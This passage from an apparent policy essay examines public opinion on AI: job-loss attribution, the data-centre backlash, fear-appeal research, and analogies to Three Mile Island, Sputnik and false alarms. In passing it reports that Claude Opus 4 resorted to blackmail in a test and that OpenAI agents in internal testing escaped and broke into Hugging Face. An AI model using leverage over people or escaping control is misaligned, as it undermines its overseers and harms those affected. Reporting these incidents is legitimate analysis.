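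Some evidence points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while the share in the wider economy barely changed. That fits the growing pessimism among people under 30.

Another study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), found an effect on wages but no detectable effect on employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations where people used AI most, with the largest effect on the lowest paid. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment company, and their data stop before 2026. If they are right, the early harm from AI is to people's pay, and counting layoffs or jobs would not reveal it.

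AI seems to have begun to hurt employment in a few fields. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs calls the impact "increasingly visible", but in its August research the bank still described it as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

### Why it is hard to blame AI for a lost job

When a company that used to hire ten graduates a year for white-collar jobs hires six, the four who would have been hired never find out. They apply elsewhere, and perhaps blame themselves or the economy. Journalists and pollsters can't interview them because nobody knows who they are. The chatbot lawsuits, by contrast, each have a named victim and often a saved conversation.

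Even people who lose a job often can't tell why. One freelance writer told Reuters she suspected AI had played a role in her losing work writing letters to officials. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025), 73% of 139 people who had lost a job said AI had nothing to do with it, 13% said it had, and 14% weren't sure. The sample is small, and the answers depend on what employers told people. Gallup, quoted in HR Dive (2026), warns that AI may influence a company's internal decisions even when nobody tells the workers.

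In summer 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask a larger sample, 1,250 American workers, whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI (Dixon, 2026, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*). But everyone surveyed was employed at the time, so the survey missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

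Employers know more than their workers about why jobs are cut, but they have reasons to mislead. A company that cuts staff because sales are falling, or because it hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Investors evidently want to hear about this, since more than half of the larger listed American IT companies discussed AI and labour together when reporting third-quarter results. A company whose customers dislike AI has the opposite incentive, and can call its cuts a reorganisation.

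Sometimes it isn't clear even inside the company whether AI caused a layoff. Suppose a company dismisses 500 people to pay for AI hardware, and no AI system takes over their work. Their former colleagues might have to do it instead. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". AI caused the 500 layoffs in one sense, but they aren't evidence of what it can do.

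Job losses may become harder to attribute to AI as they grow. Joseph Briggs, another Goldman economist, finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the largest wave of AI layoffs will come in a recession, when many people would have lost their jobs anyway.

### The revolt against data centres

Nobody has any trouble finding a data centre. Opposition to new ones grew very quickly in 2026:

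- By the end of June, local governments had adopted more than 300 bans or moratoriums (temporary pauses) since 2023, most of them in 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*.
- On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. It lasts up to a year and covers sites that draw at least 50 megawatts, as Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*, explain.
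- On 18 July, people held 142 protests in 42 states, the Center for AI Safety reports. Humans First, a conservative campaign group, coordinated them.
- By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures, and in 46 of them the side that wanted tighter control won, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

By August, Ballotpedia (2026), which tracks American elections, had identified only eight certified local measures. The 46 victories aren't a fair sample of the country, because measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. But national polls show majority opposition too. In March, Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one.

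Electricity costs are the most common complaint. When a utility builds power lines and plants to serve a data centre, it may spread part of the cost across all its customers' bills. Among opponents in the Quinnipiac poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. In a July survey published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 53% of registered voters were very concerned about higher bills and 50% about officials making deals without public input. The question about deals included the phrase "sidelining voters who deserve a say", which invites agreement.

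McDermott and Sanders reported that in September 2025 people were already more worried about AI's effect on the environment than about the effects of other industries that worsen climate change. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) says that concern has risen over the year since.

#### Why a building is easier to oppose than a model

A data centre is built in a particular place, where the town council usually has legal power over what a developer can build. Neighbours can go to a public hearing before construction starts and ask for a vote. Councils have no such power over a new AI model. A company can train one without asking the public, and people everywhere can use it the day it comes out.

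Residents also give up little by refusing a data centre. They may lose some tax revenue and jobs, but they can still use any chatbot on the market. This is the AI debate's closest equivalent to swapping a spray can for stick deodorant, although that swap reduced the shopper's use of CFCs, and refusing a data centre need not reduce anyone's use of AI.

Local politicians can act without waiting for anyone else. Lochbuie, Colorado, adopted a five-year moratorium. Its mayor argues in *Your Town or City Can Be the Next* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, that local measures are the best tool available while Congress refuses to regulate. Some places now act before anyone applies to build. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for "mega data centers" when it approved a moratorium on them a week after the midterms.

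Local pauses on data centres do not always pass easily. The Memphis council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, which therefore failed, and then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5. State governments have been slower than towns, and Aton (2026) describes governors and legislators as hesitant to follow New York in *Coming to a county near you*.

### What these harms can reveal about catastrophic risk

Job losses could be a rough proxy for what AI can do. An agent that can replace a programmer for a whole day can probably also carry out a long cyberattack, so mass layoffs of programmers would be a reason to take dangerous capabilities more seriously.

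But job losses also depend on how many companies adopt AI, what it costs and whether customers tolerate it. Only 25% of American workplaces were using AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's article. Even where people use it, they often hand over tasks rather than whole jobs. Epoch AI (2026) found in July that one in five workers said AI did most or all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Developers could therefore build an extremely dangerous model while unemployment was still low, and a call centre could dismiss hundreds of people because of a chatbot that posed no risk of catastrophe. Job loss would probably be a late warning of catastrophe and point to the wrong models.

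Electricity bills are even worse evidence of AI risk. A data centre that streams films also uses power and water, and neither bill depends on whether a model is safe. The total computing power of all data centres is more informative, because developers need a lot of it to train frontier models. But residents who see a data centre being built can't tell from that what its computers will do.

### Whether economic grievance can carry safety policy

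People could still support sensible safety rules for unrelated reasons. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter suggests that if opinion keeps turning against AI, there may be strong support for other measures to control the pace of development. *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, argues that ballot measures limiting data centre construction could substantially reduce AI capacity, because training depends on data centres. On this view, voters who care only about their bills would slow frontier development.

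Local moratoriums are binding, unlike the companies' accord with the White House, and they apply before a data centre is built. Disclosure might be even more useful. The most popular position in ARI's poll, at 42%, was that data centres bring benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents. A public register of large data centres and their power use wouldn't show what the computers were doing, but inspectors checking compliance with an agreed slowdown would at least know where to look.

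The best evidence against the hopeful case is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Concern about AI in general did not rise with it, as it should have if the anger were spreading. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

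In the same survey, people's expectations of AI's effect on the country varied with how much they used it, but their views on a local data centre varied much less. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. A local data centre was opposed by 64% of the first group and 60% of the second. The researchers conclude that even heavy users have concrete worries about their own neighbourhoods.

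This doesn't rule out a slower effect, since four months is a short time and the interviews ended the day after the July protests. Support for regulation was also high before the revolt began, so campaigners may need to organise existing supporters more than win new ones. But the survey suggests that opposition to a local data centre can rise substantially without increasing support for regulating AI itself.

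Much of that opposition could also disappear if companies met the complaints. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for a group that campaigns for clean energy, calls voters' views "deeply fluid" and says they are receptive to local data centres that run on wind and solar power. The client had an interest in that answer, but *CAP Poll Shows How Americans Want Policymakers To Lower Electricity Bills* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, also reports support for making data centres pay their fair share of power costs. A company could pay its share, build its own solar farm and still train the same model. It is hard to say how many opponents would remain, because Quinnipiac offered them only three reasons to choose from, none of which was dislike of AI.

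Even a lasting moratorium may only move a data centre to another town. If 20 towns could host it and 19 refuse, the developer builds in the twentieth. Refusals would slow AI development only if enough towns refused to cause a shortage of sites, and with global AI investment of more than $1 trillion in 2026, companies have plenty of money to look for alternatives, including abroad. A national limit would be harder to avoid, but Humans First doesn't support a national or state ban, because it wants each community to decide for itself.

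The remedies for job loss have even less to do with AI safety. King's College London found that 57% of people in Britain expect AI to cause widespread unemployment, and the public strongly supports tighter regulation and government-backed retraining (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*). Retraining might help a dismissed accountant a great deal, but it does nothing to keep an AI agent under control. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That could be good economic policy, but it would give the government a new reason not to slow AI down, because carers' wages would depend on AI profits.

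The two grievances also conflict. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs it could attribute to AI. Among people who told Quinnipiac they would welcome a data centre, 77% gave job creation as a reason. An electrician building a data centre and a graduate who can't find office work may both be worried about their living, but they would vote differently on a moratorium. Campaigners who want both in the same coalition would probably do better to ask for something that wouldn't take work from either, such as independent safety audits of AI models.

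## Whether fear leads people to support action

Campaigners can also try to frighten people about catastrophe itself, instead of appealing to concerns about jobs or electricity bills. Health campaigns have used fear for decades, for example on cigarette packets, so psychologists have plenty of evidence about when it changes behaviour. Much less of that evidence is about support for laws, and very little is about AI.

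### How a fear appeal works in theory

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to act against it. According to an influential theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people who receive a fear appeal make two judgements (Witte, 1995, *Generating Effective Risk Messages*).

People first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no more thought. In 1988 US officials said about 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and the problem was easy to fix, but few people responded, because most assumed their own homes were fine.

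If the threat does seem serious, people then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably buy some, but someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help may deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it. Witte's "critical point" is where the threat starts to seem bigger than anything people can do about it.

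AI catastrophe looks like a hard case for this theory, since the harm could hardly be worse and most people can't do much about it. Witte considers nuclear reactor accidents a similarly hard case. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French power stations, only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

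The theory fits politics awkwardly, though. Witte counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours, along with denial, as ways of managing fear. But anger might well help to close a reactor, even though it doesn't help anyone avoid a personal risk such as sunburn. A message about AI that made people angry could therefore fail by Witte's standard and still do what a campaigner wanted.

### What hundreds of experiments found

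Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is a modest effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, instead of 50%.

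Fear appeals that told people they could act, or that acting would help, had an effect size of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. Witte was right that efficacy matters, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. The effects of very frightening and moderately frightening messages did not measurably differ. This comparison used only 21 samples, so a moderate gain or loss from the more frightening messages is possible.

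*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of reassurance separately, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Telling people the recommended action was effective made fear appeals work better, but telling them they were capable of doing it made no detectable difference. If the same is true of AI, campaigners should spend less time explaining how easy it is to write to a senator and more time explaining what the proposed law would prevent.

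*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute over whether fear works. Opponents argue that it mostly triggers defensive reactions. One earlier meta-analysis found no clear effect on behaviour, but it included only eight comparisons.

#### From vaccines to legislation

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 202 samples about health and only 13 about the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was similar, at 0.24, but the true effect could plausibly be close to zero.

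There are good reasons to expect fear to affect support for an AI law differently from the decision to get a tetanus vaccine. The vaccine protects the person who gets it, whatever anyone else does, whereas a voter who supports an AI law depends on millions of other voters, a legislature and the companies that have to obey. People also rarely dispute that tetanus is dangerous, but they have to be convinced that AI is dangerous before a message about it can frighten them.

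In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the result on the same day, and they often measured what people said they would do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, the frightening message made no difference.

Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions as for habits. This is more encouraging for campaigners, because signing a petition is more like getting a vaccine than giving up smoking.

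### Frightening pictures of climate change

Climate change is a closer parallel because it also requires governments to act. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's *Fear Won't Do It* (2009) concluded from two studies that frightening images attract attention but are generally a poor way to get people personally involved.

*Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) reviews later studies in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which photographs of floods, melting ice and cracked earth made climate change feel important but left people feeling less able to do anything about it. Another team found much the same in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. People who watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden ice age, became more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events were less likely. This is a reason to doubt that *Terminator* will persuade people about AI risk.

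But when Hart and Feldman showed a large American sample mock news stories with a flood photograph in 2016, the photograph didn't change how important people thought the issue was or whether they felt able to act. O'Neill suggests that the results may differ because the earlier studies examined people's reactions to images in depth. People who study a set of pictures closely may feel helpless in a way they wouldn't while reading the news. The claim that frightening images make people feel helpless is plausible, but less certain than the title "Fear Won't Do It" implies.

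### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to frightening people about extinction because they think people can only worry about so much, and that those who fear a future catastrophe will care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* cites and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

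*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, that May, included 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

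The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms. The June experiment repeated all three measures.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
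| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the critics' claim. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger June experiment. Of the six changes, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after the correction. In all the groups, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

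This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss other harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the paper, goes further and says people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts, offers some support for this. Voters who thought an AI catastrophe likely also tended to expect AI to cause a financial meltdown, though that could simply mean some people are pessimistic about everything.

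Ratings also can't test the most plausible version of the critics' claim, which is that the two kinds of harm compete for front-page space and legislative time, even if worry itself isn't limited. A fairer test would have people divide a fixed budget between the two.

### Which messages about AI persuade people

#### Fear and hope

For an Oxford master's dissertation, 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or were in a control group. One article was frightening, one stressed promising ways to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. Johanna reports in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* that the frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more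 than the others did.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. Support was slightly higher among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more convinced that regulation would work and found the article more credible. This matches what Bigsby and Albarracín found in health research. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because it used only one article of each kind, something other than emotional tone could explain the results.

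*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, at least briefly, and stories about individual victims increased it more than statistics did.

#### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly avoid talking about extinction. They tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

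This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them changed people's minds, so even the message that came last could be persuasive. The winning theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to people becoming defensive when reminded of death. The health experiments give limited support to this explanation. When researchers measured the result on the same day, fear appeals that mentioned death still worked, but their effect was smaller, at 0.16 compared with 0.34 for those that didn't.

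#### Warnings from executives and a real incident

In summer 2026, the consulting firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on groups of conservatives and liberals. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and catastrophic risk began to seem plausible to both groups.

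Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified. The incident could be persuasive when someone explained it clearly, but few people had come across an explanation, which may be partly why national polls moved so little after July.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. The July groups had supported all six proposed policies, such as federal testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey data, similarly found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. Fear may be less necessary for winning support than campaigners assume.

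#### How long the effect lasts

Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction, and the host then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the topic, the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

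The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask the audience again later, and persuasion often fades quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which wasn't about AI risk, human persuaders' effect on opinions fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 at follow-up, and AI persuaders' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the Harvard talk faded as fast as the human persuaders' did, less than half a point would remain.

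The effects of fear appeals might last longer than that. In the 27 health samples where researchers waited more than two weeks to measure them, the effects were no smaller than in samples measured on the first day. But these were different experiments, so they don't show that any one message kept its effect.

### Why people expect catastrophe and rank it low

These experiments mostly measured perceived risk or support for a policy, and both were already fairly high. But voters don't treat AI as a priority, even those who told The Argument that it was likely to cause human extinction.

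One possible explanation is that a catastrophe nobody has experienced may feel distant, even to people who say it is likely. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. This is consistent with that explanation, since people seem more willing to act on what they can see. But making a distant harm feel closer may not be enough. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents who read letters written as if from a warmer future felt more empathy for people living in 2050, but didn't become more supportive of climate policy or give more to charity.

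People may also feel helpless, as Witte's theory predicts for anyone who sees a terrible threat and no effective response. Some liberals in the Engagious groups liked the proposed rules but expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A voter who thinks that way could sensibly put health care first, because a government can at least do something about it.

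It is also possible that many people don't really believe what they told the pollster, since calling extinction "likely" doesn't commit them to anything. That would explain why people who gave that answer were barely more likely than others to rank AI highly. Distance and helplessness could also explain this, but only if they cancelled almost all of the effect of sincerely believing that everyone might die.

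Support for regulation looks firmer than belief in extinction. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters still chose rules when the question named a drawback. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, set most policies against the strongest objection to them and still found majorities for oversight, ranging from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. But respondents only read about the drawbacks, so their support may not hold if they experience them.

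#### How to tell the explanations apart

Pollsters could check whether people mean their answers by asking them again a month later. Suppose only 15% of voters sincerely think extinction is likely, and each of the other 85% has a 14% chance of choosing that answer without much thought. The poll would show about 27%, as the real one did, but only about 62% of the people who said "likely" the first time would say it again. If they had all meant it and hadn't changed their minds, nearly all of them would. Researchers could also offer people a small bonus and see whether they give some of it to an organisation working on AI safety.

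An experiment could test whether distance, helplessness or both keep people who say extinction is likely from ranking AI higher among the country's problems. Researchers would randomly assign such people to three groups. The first would read that catastrophe could come within a few years and affect their own families, the second that a particular law would substantially reduce the risk, and the third something unrelated. All three groups would then answer an open question about the country's most important problems. A higher ranking for AI in the first group than in the third would suggest that distance was part of the problem, and a higher ranking in the second would suggest that helplessness was.

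About 7% of the people who expect extinction now rank AI as a top issue. A study would need about 535 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Finding enough participants would mean screening roughly 6,000 voters, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

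## How vivid signals can misdirect policy or provoke backlash

Even if more voters ranked AI as a top issue, governments could still respond badly. Alarmed governments have sometimes restricted one danger but left people exposed to a worse one, or rushed to build more of what they feared. People who raise an alarm can also lose their audience or become targets.

### Three Mile Island and the wrong target

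On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control-room instruments showed it as closed, so the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

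The regulator introduced stricter rules on equipment, training and emergency planning, and says they made reactors safer. But some of the rules applied to plants already under construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the median reactor under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

Utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal instead, and air pollution from coal shortens many lives. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites an estimate that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more premature deaths a year. If fear of reactors kept coal plants running, it probably made people less safe.

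#### How much the fear cost

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) attribute about 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon emissions to the Three Mile Island accident. In their model, without the accident, the United States would have had 200 more reactors, reactors would have become about three times as powerful, and nuclear power would supply about 94% of the country's electricity instead of 18%. That is hard to believe, since they acknowledge that the industry already had cost overruns and that demand was growing too slowly to need all the announced plants.

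In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide by discouraging new reactors. The total is roughly 389 plants that were never built multiplied by 816,000 years of life for each, according to figures from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally, and they couldn't calculate how much harm those plants might have caused through meltdowns.

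Both estimates depend on how many reactors the accidents prevented. Koomey and Hultman point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011) that about 40% of American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Growth in electricity demand had slowed from about 7% a year to 3%, and interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. But high interest rates and weak demand were also hurting utilities in those years, so the count can't separate their effects from the accident's.

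Whether nuclear power's decline seems to start with Three Mile Island in 1979 or Chernobyl in 1986 depends partly on whether you count construction permits or plant openings. American regulators issued no construction permits for new reactors for about three decades after Three Mile Island, but plants already under construction kept opening during the 1980s. A graph of new plants therefore shows little change after 1979 and a collapse around the time of Chernobyl, when the backlog was running out. At least in the United States, some of the decline that looks like an effect of Chernobyl probably began when utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s.

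Fear probably made the struggling nuclear industry's problems worse. Other industries also helped to direct that fear. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies to members of Congress became linked to votes against nuclear power, and British MPs sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against it.

#### The equivalent mistake with AI

A frightened government might restrict the AI that people can see and leave more dangerous systems alone. A ban on releasing new models, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally.

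A ban could also keep older, worse-behaved models in use. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that those reactors were more likely to have accidents. If a government had frozen releases in summer 2025, people would have kept using Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test far more often than its successors.

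The counterargument is that the nuclear example depends on coal replacing nuclear power, and coal is known to kill people. If a government delays a frontier model, most people will use an existing one or do the work themselves. They may lose benefits such as faster medical research, but it is much harder to estimate how many people would die as a result. The worst outcome of AI could also be far worse than a nuclear meltdown.

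Three Mile Island is more useful for deciding how to write rules than whether to have them. Pielke suggests that regulators should have to find a substantial hazard before they can change the requirements for a plant under construction. AI regulators could similarly announce their requirements before a company starts an expensive training run, and change them later only in response to serious new evidence.

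### Sputnik and the race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, so Sputnik was a vivid signal of danger. The United States responded mostly by building up its own programs. Congress passed a law creating the space agency NASA, which President Eisenhower signed in July 1958, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

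Sputnik also helped people with other goals. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances. Its sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act, and it passed.

The fear of falling behind was partly mistaken. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that US Air Force intelligence forecast in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of that year, and the United States was never behind. But John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed gap, and the Air Force had an interest in high estimates. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

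#### DeepSeek as a new Sputnik

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 but cost far less to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* (The Diplomat, 2025), which reports his remark, argues that American technology executives have a financial interest in talk of a race. *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, concludes that the United States should keep "running ever faster".

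Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist, on how to pass a policy in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 1957, a Senate committee clerk similarly suggested using Sputnik to win support for federal aid to education.

DeepSeek's effect on government policy is less clear. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* points out that President Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 56%, the opposite of the response to Sputnik. American companies were already racing before DeepSeek gave them a new argument for it. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project costing up to $500 billion, six days before DeepSeek's success caused a crash in technology shares.

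#### Whether public opinion would prevent a race

Most Americans seem to put AI safety ahead of competition with other countries. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% put keeping a lead over other countries first. The question may have favored the safety option, because it didn't mention any drawbacks or name China. But different wording probably wouldn't reverse such a wide gap.

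The Sputnik episode gives reason to doubt that this majority will decide policy. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records a discussion of polls from the months after the launch. In one, only 13% of Americans thought their country had fallen dangerously behind, while 46% thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. The social psychologist Donald Michael said that if Sputnik had caused any trauma, it "occurred in Washington". Politicians had judged the public mood from newspapers and one another. They could make the same mistake about AI, especially since so few voters name it as a priority.

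#### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when two rival states would rather pause than race towards superintelligence. A simplified version with mostly invented numbers shows the idea. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If a country wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both countries *C*. Each country has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a country that races while the other pauses has a 90% chance. These are one country's expected payoffs:

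| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once *C* is above about 2, meaning a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 22. Between those values, each country should pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections and diplomacy matter most in that range.

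Roussel and colleagues also find that countries are more inclined to race when they are more certain that superintelligence is possible. The effect of a vivid signal therefore depends on what it shows. A rival's impressive new model makes superintelligence look more achievable, which encourages racing. An escape like the one in July makes a catastrophe look more likely or more damaging, which favours a pause. One event can do both, because agents that break into a company also show how capable they are. Campaigners who want restraint should probably emphasise the failure of control more than the skill of the attack.

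### False alarms and lost credibility

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions, but farmers adopted more productive crops and the deaths never reached the scale he predicted. Critics of environmental warnings still bring up the book.

In the "cry wolf" effect, people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Studies of weather warnings find that the effect exists but is weaker than the fable suggests. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A fairly large increase in that share (one standard deviation) went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked coastal residents about two hurricanes in 1996 and found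 that an earlier needless evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time.

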